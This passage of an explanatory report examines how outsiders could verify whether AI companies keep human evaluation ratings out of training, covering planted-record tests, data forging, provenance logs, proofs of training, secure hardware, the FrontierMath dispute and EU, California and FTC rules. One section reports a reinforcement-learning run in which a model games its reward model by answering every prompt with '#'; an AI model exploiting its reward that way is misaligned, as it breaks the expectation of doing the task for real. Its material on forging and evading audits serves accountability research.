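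The calculation holds only if the lottery is random and nothing else in the training data depends on its result. The auditor also needs the chatbot's probabilities, which the company may not provide. A company that wants to hide its use of the ratings could delete strange codes before training.

Exact text rarely passes through a reward model into the finished model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues tested this at Google with models that complete computer code, in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024). They made up 100 file paths that looked like personal information, put one at random into each of 1,489 examples, and labeled those examples as good. They then gave the trained models the start of each example and checked whether the models reproduced the rest. They did the same with whole lines of code from other examples.

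| Training method | Planted file paths reproduced | Other examples reproduced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the examples | 50% | 17.6% |
| Learning directly from preferences | 0.6% | 18.2 to 19.5% |
| Through a reward model | 0% | 0.9% |

The middle row comes from different models, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. Reproducing a text is also much harder than ranking it above random alternatives, so a lottery test might find traces that this experiment missed. Still, the final model never produced a planted path, even though the reward model had clearly learned to give those paths high scores.

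The reward model did pass on a preference. When Pappu and colleagues set only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model, the final model answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python code. They suspect that the reward model favored comments because comments made up 40 to 50 percent of the lines in one group of examples, all labeled as good. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces, and a model often writes comments by itself but would almost never produce an invented file path by chance.

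For ratings, planting preferences might therefore work better than planting codes. A contractor could take 500 pairs of interchangeable words, such as "sofa" and "couch", and toss a coin to decide which word the planted votes favor in each pair. If the finished chatbot leaned toward the favored word in 300 of the 500 pairs, the chance of a result at least that strong by luck would be less than 1 in 100,000. None of these studies tried this design. The reward model might learn too little from a few votes per pair, and the planted votes would slightly distort the evaluation.

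### Why the weights can't prove that a company didn't use a record

The main theoretical objection to clearing a company by inspecting its model's weights is that the weights don't reveal which data the developer used. Different training data can produce the same model, or nearly the same one. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) makes this point about machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model.

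At each step of training, the algorithm takes a batch of records, works out how each one would change the parameters, and applies the average change. In a model with a single parameter, if the egg record would raise the parameter by 5 and another record would raise it by 1, the average is 3. Two different records that would raise it by 2 and 4 give the same average. A company could train on the first batch and claim to have used the second, because both batches produce the same model. Researchers call this forging. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) considers a related dispute, in which a model's owner wants to refute a claim that a record was in the training data.

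Later work suggests that forging is much harder in practice, since a replacement batch has to match the change in millions or billions of parameters. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) proves that an exact match is impossible for one simple type of network when each batch holds a single record. The proof doesn't cover real batches, which are much larger. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) finds that only a tiny share of possible records would produce nearly the same change as a given one. It considers only one replaced step, so it leaves open whether a forger could make an error at one step and correct it later. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defenses against two known forging methods, using proofs made during training.

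These replies help someone who can check a company's account of each training step, but not an outsider who has only the weights. The outsider would have to rule out every training run that uses the ratings and ends with the same model.

If ratings were used only to select a model, an outsider can't tell by examining that model alone. Suppose a company trains 20 versions without using any ratings, then releases the one that raters like best. The company doesn't need to forge anything, because that version's weights really did come from a training run without ratings. The weights would be exactly the same if the company had picked that version by lottery.

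### What a positive or a negative result justifies

The odds formula from the section on selection also applies here. Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't train on a record, and accepts the published error rates:

| Test | Probability of use after a positive result | After a negative result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7% detected, 0.1% false alarms | 99% | 48% |
| 46% detected, 5% false alarms | 90% | 36% |
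| 4% detected, 5% false alarms | 44% | 50% |

A positive result can be strong evidence, but only if the false alarm rate is accurate for the chatbot being tested. With planted records or a random split, the tester can calculate that rate, and a clear positive result justifies concluding that the records influenced training. That would contradict a claim of level 1 or level 2 separation, depending on how the records influenced training. The tester still wouldn't know whether the company acted deliberately or a contractor reused the records. Without planted records or a random split, a positive result justifies asking the company for its training records, but not accusing it of lying.

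A negative result is weak evidence that ratings weren't used, though it counts for more if the same test has found known training records in a similar chatbot trained by the same method. Even then, it could only make level 1 more plausible, or level 2 if the test has been shown to work through a reward model. It can't support a claim of level 3 or level 4, because selection and a developer's knowledge of the results may leave no trace of individual ratings.

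In Google's case, an outsider would first need some of the Gemini ratings, which Google and its contractors don't publish. Even with those ratings, the outsider should expect a negative result whether Google used them only for measurement or to train a reward model.

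## What records would show how ratings were used?

If a company logs every use of its ratings, an auditor can trace a rating into a model even when the finished model shows no sign of it. Showing that a rating never reached the model is much harder, because the auditor must also know that the log is complete. Researchers have built tools that can prove what went into a training run, but so far have tested them only on fairly small models or on brief extra training of larger ones.

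### What to record for each rating

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey, uses "provenance" for the origin of data and "lineage" for what happens to it later. An auditor of ratings needs both. Suppose a rater reads the answer "About a week" to the question about hard-boiled eggs and marks it as good. A full record of this rating, R, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Identifier | R-1042 |
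| Rater | Code 317, employed by a contractor |
| Guidelines | Version 8 |
| Permitted purpose | Evaluation only |
| Copies | Contractor's server, evaluation database, an analyst's spreadsheet |
| Made from it | March quality score, autorater version 4 |

The rater's code and the guideline version help an auditor notice when the same people or rules also produced training data. The list of copies matters because a rating copied into a spreadsheet doesn't keep its label from the main database.

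The permitted purpose should also apply to anything people make from the rating. If R is for evaluation only, an autorater that engineers adjusted with R is too. A company that claims level 3 separation would also have to log decisions, such as "kept version 7 because its score was higher".

Getting every team and every script to log each use of a rating is much harder than storing the records. At 1,000 bytes each, a million records fill one gigabyte.

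### Following one rating into a model

R could reach a model in four steps without anyone ignoring its label:

1. In March, the company collects R and logs it as "evaluation only".
2. In April, engineers calibrate an autorater that scores answers from 0 to 10. Using R and 999 other ratings, they look for the cutoff that best separates the answers raters called good from those they called bad.
3. In June, another team needs to clean up 10 million questions and answers from the web. It borrows the autorater and keeps every answer that scores at or above the cutoff.
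4. In July, the company trains a model on what is left.

Suppose the autorater gives R's answer a 6.4. A cutoff of 6 agrees with the raters on 812 of the 1,000 answers and a cutoff of 7 on 811, so the engineers choose 6. If R's rater had marked the answer as bad, a cutoff of 6 would have agreed on 811 and a cutoff of 7 on 812, so the engineers would have chosen 7. The June team might then have kept 3 million answers instead of 4 million. The cutoff always depends on the 1,000 ratings together, though a single rating will rarely decide it.

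The April engineers could reasonably think that calibrating an autorater was part of evaluation. Level 2 failed in June, when a team that may never have heard of R used the autorater as a filter. These log entries would expose the path:

| Entry | Operation | Inputs | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Rating | Answer, guidelines version 8 | R |
| April | Calibration | Autorater version 3, R and 999 other ratings | Autorater version 4 |
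| June | Filtering | 10 million web answers, autorater version 4 | Dataset D |
| July | Training | Dataset D, starting parameters | The model |

An auditor can trace the model back to D, D to the autorater, and the autorater to R. The weak point is usually the June entry, because engineers tend to think of a filter as software, not data, and may write only "web answers, quality filter, cutoff 6". A search back from the model then ends at web text, and a search forward from R ends at an autorater that the company lists as an evaluation tool.

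Outsiders could trace WMT's ratings to TranslateGemma because Google had published both links, from the ratings to the metric and from the metric to the training examples.

Test data can travel the same way. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents read the documentation of datasets for the later stages of training, and mapped 971 links among 430 of them. One dataset, Caco-1.3M, contained 38 percent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark Omni-MATH. Its creators had not included the benchmark directly, but the problems had come in through two other datasets. Tracing links through documentation fails when a dataset's creators don't name their sources.

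### How complete are today's records?

Public documentation rarely includes the fields an auditor would need. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 rating and labeling tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks whose papers reported it |
| --- | --- |
| How researchers recruited the annotators | 90.4% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
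| Guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers that used human judgments to evaluate models left out more details than papers that used them to build datasets. The exact percentages are uncertain because an AI model extracted the details, and it matched the researchers' agreed answers about 80 percent of the time. The true reporting rates may be lower, because the search favored papers that emphasize human annotation.

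Records of individual judgments are rarer still. *VIDS* (2026), which proposes a documentation standard for medical images, gave four well-known datasets an average of 0.4 out of 5 for provenance. Three of them had no provenance for individual annotations. Old datasets will do badly against a new standard, but the lack of annotation provenance in those three doesn't depend on how strict the standard is.

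Dataset documentation also often omits the permitted purpose. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that dataset pages usually describe the contents, but only a couple named uses the creators advised against. The study found no information on how creators managed older versions, which an auditor would need to determine what a model was trained on.

AI companies publish even less about their training data. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the average company scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the drop may come from new questions and newly added companies. But Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls the industry "systemically opaque" about training data and notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

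All of this evidence concerns what people publish. A company may keep much better records internally, if only to find out why a model got worse.

### Why non-use is harder to prove than use

One log entry can prove that a company used a rating, because the company has no reason to invent evidence against itself. If the log lists R among the inputs to the July training job, the auditor needs no other evidence, as long as the entry also records what the job did with R. A job may have opened the ratings file only to delete matching prompts from the training data.

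To prove that it didn't use R, the company needs a complete list of inputs for everything that shaped the model, including filters, reward models and the models that generated training text. It also needs to show that no other training run took place. Otherwise it could train a reward model on the ratings without recording it, use that model to pick the best of a million generated answers, and log those answers as ordinary training data.

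A company might instead offer what *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* calls a "proof of repudiation", which shows that the company could have produced the same model without R, but not that it actually did so.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to rule out hidden runs. A tamper-proof processor beside each AI chip would issue signed receipts for the chip's work, including hashes of the data. The company would then disclose receipts for all its computing and show that they add up to the full capacity of its data centers. The paper calls this compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the auditor must know the total capacity from a separate source. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related system in which a trusted data center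 re-runs some of the declared work to confirm it.

These proposals are designed to detect very large training runs, and training on ratings takes far less computation. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours a month, and can account for 99 percent of those hours. If training a reward model takes 80 chip-hours, the remaining 72,000 would be enough to train 900 of them. Choosing the autorater's cutoff would take seconds on an unmonitored laptop.

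Controlling access may therefore work better than accounting for every run. A company could encrypt its ratings and have an outside party hold the key. That party would release the key only to an approved scoring program running in a secure enclave, like the one in the double-blind pilot. Training jobs could not read the encrypted ratings, so an auditor would need to check only that program and how the key is handled, instead of a whole data center. But this would not protect any unencrypted copies of the ratings, and people could still act on the scores the program produces.

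### Commitments and append-only logs

A cryptographic commitment lets an auditor check later that a company hasn't changed its records, without the company having to publish them. The company combines a record with a random number, computes a hash of the two and publishes the hash. If it later shows the auditor a different record, the hash won't match. Without the random number, outsiders could guess a short record and check the guess against the published hash.

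For a whole dataset, the company can build a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing pairs of the results until one hash is left. With about a million ratings, the company can prove that R is in the committed dataset by revealing R and 20 hashes.

An append-only log works in a similar way. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If an outsider receives the latest hash every day, the company can't change earlier entries without being detected. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger of this kind, but notes that it protects the records without proving that the training happened as described. Someone can also fail to write an entry.

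*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out another weakness of hashes, which is that a tiny change in wording gives a completely different hash. If an engineer copies R into a training file and changes one comma, a search for R's hash won't find the copy.

The company should also commit to its data and model before the auditor chooses what to check. If it knows which ratings the auditor will ask about, it can prepare a list that omits them. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several schemes for certifying models and found that most either didn't specify when the company sees the audit data or took the company's training data or model on trust.

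### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, went beyond protecting records and tested whether the declared data had really produced the model. The company gives the auditor its data, its code and copies of the model saved during training, known as checkpoints. The check then has three parts:

1. The company must compute a number, the seed, from the hashes of all its training examples. The seed determines the model's random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example would change both, which makes it very hard to find a false dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
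2. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint fits the examples that supposedly came just before it.
3. The auditor repeats the training between a few suspicious checkpoints and compares the results.

The second part works because a model briefly fits the text it has just seen better than other text. For an example d, the measure is

M(d) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d

Loss is lower when the model gives a text a higher probability. If the average loss on unseen texts is 3.2 and the loss on d is 2.9, then M is 0.3. M should jump right after the model trains on d.

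The auditor can't run this test on examples the company hides, so the auditor has to repeat the training to find them. In an experiment with GPT-2, repeating the training exposed a stretch whose data included 5 percent undeclared computer code. Repeating all of the training would be more thorough, but it would take about as much computation as the original. An auditor who repeats only a few stretches can miss a modest amount of hidden data, such as 100,000 votes. At 500 tokens (short pieces of text) each, those votes would total 50 million tokens, or 0.6 percent of the 8.8 billion in the GPT-2 run.

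The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training text during the run, so the company can't fix the data in advance. It might work for the reward model, which learns from a fixed set of votes, but Choi and colleagues didn't test that.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks training while it happens. It records a hash of the data and a fingerprint of the parameters at every step, signs each entry, and repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. If a company made 100 undeclared steps, random repetition alone would miss all of them 37 percent of the time, but with 500 undeclared steps that chance falls below 1 percent. The fingerprints provide further protection.

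An auditor can use the finished record to check whether the run included a particular text. This comes closer to proving non-use than most tools do, but it covers only the training itself. In the example with R, the July record would correctly show that R was not in the training data, even though R was used to help choose that data. The auditor would need similar records for the calibration in April and the filtering in June. The system also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the company's computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the company can't reverse-engineer it.

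### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as a proof that a company trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, which reveals nothing else about the model or the dataset. The auditor doesn't have to see the data or trust a chip maker.

To make the proof, the company turns every calculation in training into equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. This takes enormous computing resources. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, which fits on one graphics processor only because the program handles one layer at a time.

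The largest published proofs of this kind cover LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs of all parts of a LoRA step for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues put the proving time at 122 to 249 seconds per step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the higher figure, proving 1,000 steps of reward model training would take almost three days, while the training itself would take about four minutes.

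*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step and a final proof that a laptop can check in under 0.2 seconds. It also ties the proof to the data's provenance and to a policy. For ratings, the policy could forbid training on records labeled "evaluation only".

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving a model's score on test texts instead. The company commits to a finished model before the auditor chooses the texts, so it can't adapt the model to the test after seeing it. This meets part of what level 4 requires, but it doesn't show what data the model trained on.

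Secure hardware, such as the enclave in the double-blind pilot, is much faster. If the verified program also hashes its inputs, the auditor gets a reliable list for that run. Recent Intel and NVIDIA chips extend the protection to the graphics processors and the links between them, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. But many computers protect only the main processor, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes full-scale training inside such an enclave as often impractical.

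The main weakness is physical access. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that chip makers have accepted weaker protection against physical attack in return for speed. That trade is reasonable for a customer renting a computer from a cloud provider, but poor for an auditor checking a company that keeps the machines in its own building.

| Tool | Claim it supports | Largest model tested | Added cost |
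| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment or append-only log | The company hasn't changed its records since it published the hash | Any size | Very low |
| Choi and colleagues' tests | The declared data produced this model, apart from small additions | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated steps |
| Liu and Sharma's record | This run did or didn't include a given text | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
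| Zero-knowledge proof of LoRA | Each step used the committed data | 13 billion | About 1,000 times the step itself |
| Liang and colleagues' proof | A fixed model got this score | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations covered |
| Secure hardware | This program ran on these inputs | 70 billion, answering prompts only | Under 7% at 8 billion, near zero at 70 billion |

None of these tests approaches the scale of a leading chatbot's full training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that such proofs could work at that scale, but they also write that enforcement now relies on self-reporting because there is no technical way to verify training.

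### What no log captures

Logs can't record what people learn. A log can show that the engineer who read 50 badly rated answers opened the ratings on Monday and added training examples about drug doses on Wednesday, but not whether the ratings gave her the idea. If the log shows that nobody opened the results before the model was final, it is decent evidence of level 4, though someone may still have mentioned the scores in a meeting.

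The company's log also begins only when the ratings arrive from the contractor. The contractor may keep its own copies to calculate pay or check raters' work, and could later use them to train an autorater for another client. A company can require its contractors to keep logs and delete their copies, but an auditor would then have to inspect the contractors too.

Ratings may also have shaped the earlier models that a new model builds on. A company often starts from an earlier model's parameters or trains on text that another model wrote. Petrie and colleagues' receipts could be used to trace a model back to the random numbers its training started from, but only if every earlier run had used the same kind of hardware. When the earlier model came from another company, as when Tencent used DeepSeek-V3, its records are usually unavailable.

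Dates can rule out some models. A rating from March 2026 can't have influenced a model that was final in 2025, so an auditor who trusts both dates can leave that model out of the search. If the rating was made before the model was final, the auditor still needs the model's log.

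## What can a firm truthfully claim, and who can hold it to the claim?

A firm can truthfully claim that it keeps evaluation ratings strictly separate from training, but only for a particular set of ratings and a particular model. Disclosure laws do little to help outsiders check such a claim. The EU requires developers to describe the human judgments that helped train a model, but not to show that they kept other judgments apart for testing. California's law does not distinguish between training and testing. A firm that promises separation can therefore be held to it mainly under general rules against deception, or by an auditor it has agreed to let in.

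### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Separation | Evidence it needs | Who could check | What would falsify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No single rating changes the product" | None | The number of ratings and how the firm combines them | An engineer with the code and data | One rating that tips a launch, a setting or a filter |
| "The ratings are not training examples for this model" | Level 1 | A complete list of the model's training data | An auditor with the training log | A rating, or an answer that a rater rewrote, in that data |
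| "Nor for any model that shaped its training" | Level 2 | The same list for every reward model, filter and model that wrote training text | An auditor who can also inspect suppliers | A rating among the inputs to any of those models |
| "Nor did we use them to choose between versions" | Level 3 | A record of each decision and the reasons for it | An auditor who can read internal messages and interview staff | A decision that the team based on the ratings |
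| "Nobody building the model saw the results before it was final" | Level 4 | The date the model became final, and a log of who had the results | The outside party that held the ratings | One team member who learned a result early |

The weakest claim is almost uninformative about a large set of ratings, but it can be false for a small one, for example when a single rating could change the autorater's cutoff.

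To check any of the first three claims, an auditor needs to know what went into training, and checking the fourth also requires knowing why people made their decisions. A launch note that lists five reasons won't show whether the team would have decided differently without the ratings.

The fifth claim is stronger but can be easier to prove. Suppose a firm publishes a hash of its model's parameters and system prompt on June 3, and an outside company starts collecting 5,000 ratings of the model's answers on June 10. Those ratings didn't exist while the firm was building the model, so nobody has to inspect a training log to confirm all five claims. The outside company only has to check that the answers come from the model with that hash. The model may still have learned the same raters' preferences from their earlier work, which none of the five claims rules out.

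The firm could then write: "We stopped changing this model on June 3. Its score is based on 5,000 ratings made from June 10 to 20. We may use those ratings to build later models." Without the last sentence, readers may take a statement about one model as a permanent promise about the ratings.

### What "directly", "in aggregate" and "our models" leave open

Company statements are rarely that specific. Small changes in wording can turn a strict promise into one that allows almost anything.

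| Sentence | What the firm could still do |
| --- | --- |
| "Ratings do not affect our models" | Report the results, but not act on them in development |
| "Ratings do not train our models" | Release whichever version raters like best |
| "Ratings do not directly affect our models" | Train a reward model on the ratings and use it to train the chatbot |
| "In aggregate, ratings help us measure quality" | Anything, because the sentence names one use and rules out none |

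"Directly" has no fixed meaning in this context, and Google's statements about search show that it may not rule out even ordinary training.

When a firm says it uses ratings "in aggregate," it has usually just denied training on individual ratings. Together, these statements leave open whether it trains on the whole set.

In a firm's claim, "our models" may cover only the models it offers to customers, which leaves out reward models. Even on a broader reading, the phrase may not cover a contractor's autorater whose scores the firm uses in training. "Any model that shaped this one, whoever owns it" would cover both.

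Some firms say that they train on quality judgments. Anthropic explains in a notice about model training that human reviewers judge several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, and that this feedback helps train the model. The notice describes this work as evaluating responses, so a firm that says its raters "evaluate" answers may be using their judgments for training as well as measurement.

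### FrontierMath and the verbal agreement

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research organization Epoch AI, shows what happens when a claim that evaluation data is kept out of training rests on trust. The problems have correct answers instead of ratings, but as with ratings, a developer that holds them can use them for training or testing.

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its model o3 had solved just over 25 percent of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to Fortune (2025), an Epoch contractor complained that the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions,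 except for a holdout set of 50.

In a reply reproduced with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that Epoch had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". He added that OpenAI employees had publicly called the problems "strongly held out", which matched Epoch's understanding.

Keeping this agreement may have required only level 1 separation. The reported wording doesn't explicitly rule out training a reward model on the solutions or using scores to choose between versions of o3. The LessWrong post mentions a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems "for validation". That is weak evidence, but such use would fail level 3 without clearly breaking a promise about training. Because the agreement was verbal, outsiders had no text to consult. Fortune asked OpenAI whether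 it had trained on the problems but had received no answer by publication. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement.

The holdout set was meant to reduce the need for trust, but it wasn't ready when people first relied on it. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI and wrote that it "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". On another forum, the user bruce cited a post by Epoch's Elliot Glazer as evidence that the set didn't exist yet. Epoch clarified that it was still "finalizing" the 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive them without the solutions.

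A holdout of this size can expose memorization but not small gains. Suppose a model solves about 25 percent of both the 50 holdout problems and the other 250. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

If the model had memorized the solutions it could see, it might score 90 percent on those problems and 25 percent on the holdout, a gap too large to be luck. A 5-point gap from choosing between versions of the model would look like luck. A developer that has the problems could also pay mathematicians to solve them, so withholding the solutions makes cheating more expensive but not impossible.

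The contract limited other checks too. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. It could tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and it acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically. Epoch promised clearer disclosure for later work. Our World in Data, which publishes FrontierMath scores, now tells readers that OpenAI funded the test and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

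### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says that the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. Whether it reaches a rating depends on how the developer used the rating:

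| Use | What the template asks |
| --- | --- |
| Paid raters' votes or edited answers train the model | A narrative description, under data from human labelers or reinforcement learning |
| Users' thumbs-up clicks train the model | Whether data from user interactions trained it |
| A model's scores serve as rewards | Information about that model, sometimes including its own training data |
| An autorater filters web text | Probably nothing, because the section on synthetic data excludes models that clean data |
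| Ratings choose between versions | Nothing |

The template therefore covers level 1 fairly well and level 2 in part. It doesn't require the exact mix of data or the number of ratings, and a developer can describe human judgments without saying who made them.

In a July 2026 summary, Google (2026) stated that the data for the later stages of Gemini's training included "human-preference data". Those preferences could have come from GlobalLogic's raters, other contractors or users. Google's denial about its quality raters can still be true if a different group supplied them.

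Before enforcement began, the largest developers mostly ignored the duty. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft. When asked whether public data had trained its model, Microsoft wrote that it followed all relevant laws on personal information. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker by the same research group, the AI Accountability Lab, later listed 46 models whose summaries appeared to be missing. Some of the delay was legal, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

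The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that omits its training on human judgments from the summary therefore takes a bigger risk than a spokesperson who gives a reporter a vague answer.

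On August 24, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that regulators asked leading developers about security and outside testing, and more than 30 companies about copyright. They also contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These accounts describe no questions about the use of ratings.

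The Commission could probably ask developers about evaluation ratings. Annex XI of the AI Act requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators on testing and validation data as well as training data, where applicable. But that documentation is confidential, and the Commission has said that, when it supervises the public summaries, it won't check "whether specific content has been used". A rater who suspects her evaluation ratings were used to train a model therefore can't expect the Commission to trace them. An employee who knows they were used could report it through the whistleblower tool Mätzler describes.

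### What California requires

California's disclosure law covers evaluation ratings, but the disclosures it requires don't show what happened to them. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train a system, and it defines training to include testing and validating. The summary must describe the types of labels in any labeled data. It must also cover the data's sources or owners, how much there is, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when the developer first used it.

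A careful developer might write, "About 2 million preference votes, bought from three contractors, first used in 2023." Because the law defines "training" broadly, that sentence would be accurate whether the votes had trained a reward model or had only measured quality. The law requires the developer to disclose both uses but not to distinguish between them. A developer could list its ratings in this document and deny elsewhere that it trained on them without contradicting itself, as long as the denial used "training" in the ordinary sense.

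Actual filings are vaguer. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. It mentions information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", but not types of labels or evaluation ratings. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that Anthropic's filing is more structured, but that neither company identifies specific datasets. Orr (2026) argues more broadly in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that lists of contents reveal little about why developers made particular choices, and that the composition and labeling of such datasets remain largely undisclosed.

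Enforcement is uncertain. Parker, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, notes that the law doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. The most prominent court case is a challenge to the law by the developer xAI. Goodwin reports that xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. Orr recounts that a federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026 and that xAI appealed.

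### When a misleading claim becomes deceptive

No firm has to promise that it keeps ratings out of training, but if it does, the promise is subject to the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do.

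This test covers what readers take a claim to mean as well as its literal meaning. "Ratings do not directly train our chatbot" could be literally true and still mislead, if most readers would conclude that ratings play no part in training. The word "directly" may therefore not protect the firm legally.

Materiality is harder to show. Many people would use the same chatbot whether or not the firm had trained it on paid raters' votes. The case is stronger if a firm advertises that "independent experts rated our model best" after training on those experts' earlier ratings. A hospital might pay more because of that rating. The use of ratings could also matter to people whose private conversations the raters read.

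The FTC also expects firms to have a reasonable basis for factual advertising claims before they make them. This helps because non-use is hard to prove. A firm that advertises level 2 separation without checking its filters and reward models could be acting deceptively even if nobody can show that a rating reached the model. It is less clear how this rule would apply to a spokesperson's reply to a newspaper, which may not count as advertising.

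In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, over allegations that the company had misled users about face recognition and about deleting their photos. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The case concerned consumers' own pictures, so it is only a loose precedent for ratings that a firm bought from contractors. But it shows that a firm that makes a false statement about data can lose the model as well as face a fine or bad publicity.

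Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act themselves, though many state laws let them sue over misleading advertising. A large customer can protect itself better by using its contract to include the claim, define "training" and "model," and secure a right to inspect the logs.

### Can an auditor check the claim in confidence?

Firms have good reasons not to publish their rating records. Publishing test prompts would invalidate the test, and publishing guidelines and data mixtures would show competitors what a firm has learned about quality, often at great expense. The Commission limited its template partly to protect details of how developers curate data and train their models.

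Privacy is another concern. A log with coded names, working hours and languages may still identify a rater if only three people rate answers in Icelandic. The prompts can be private too, as in OpenAI's Project Lily, where contractors read users' conversations. Removing names from the records doesn't remove what those users wrote about themselves.

These are reasons to keep the records from the public, but not from everyone. The Google antitrust case shows that a confidential check can produce a useful public finding. The court redacted the share of search logs that Google used for RankEmbed, but published its finding that the model also trains on raters' scores. An auditor could similarly publish the level of separation, the set of ratings, the model and any exceptions, while keeping the prompts and the raters' identities secret.

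Skeptics can reply that this only moves trust from the firm to the auditor. If the firm pays, it can choose an auditor who asks easy questions, or limit the job to level 1 and then advertise that it passed an audit. A confidentiality agreement might also stop the auditor from reporting a failure. Although Epoch wasn't auditing OpenAI, it needed permission to name its sponsor, which shows how a contract can hide a conflict of interest from the public.

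Some of these problems have practical solutions. Once the firm has committed to its records, the auditor could choose which ratings to trace. The contract could require publication of both the fee and the result, good or bad. The auditor should also be free to report that it couldn't finish the check, for example because a contractor refused access. A regulator could appoint the auditor or do the work itself. Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

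Even a regulator with full access to the data would struggle to confirm level 3, because it depends on the reasons for decisions. Martino Lena points out that developers don't have to disclose choices that shape the model, such as when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling developers how to make them. For ratings, an entry might record that the team compared six versions, saw the ratings for all six and released the third. The entry would reveal no prompt, rater or valuable trade secret, but it would show that the firm can't claim level 3.
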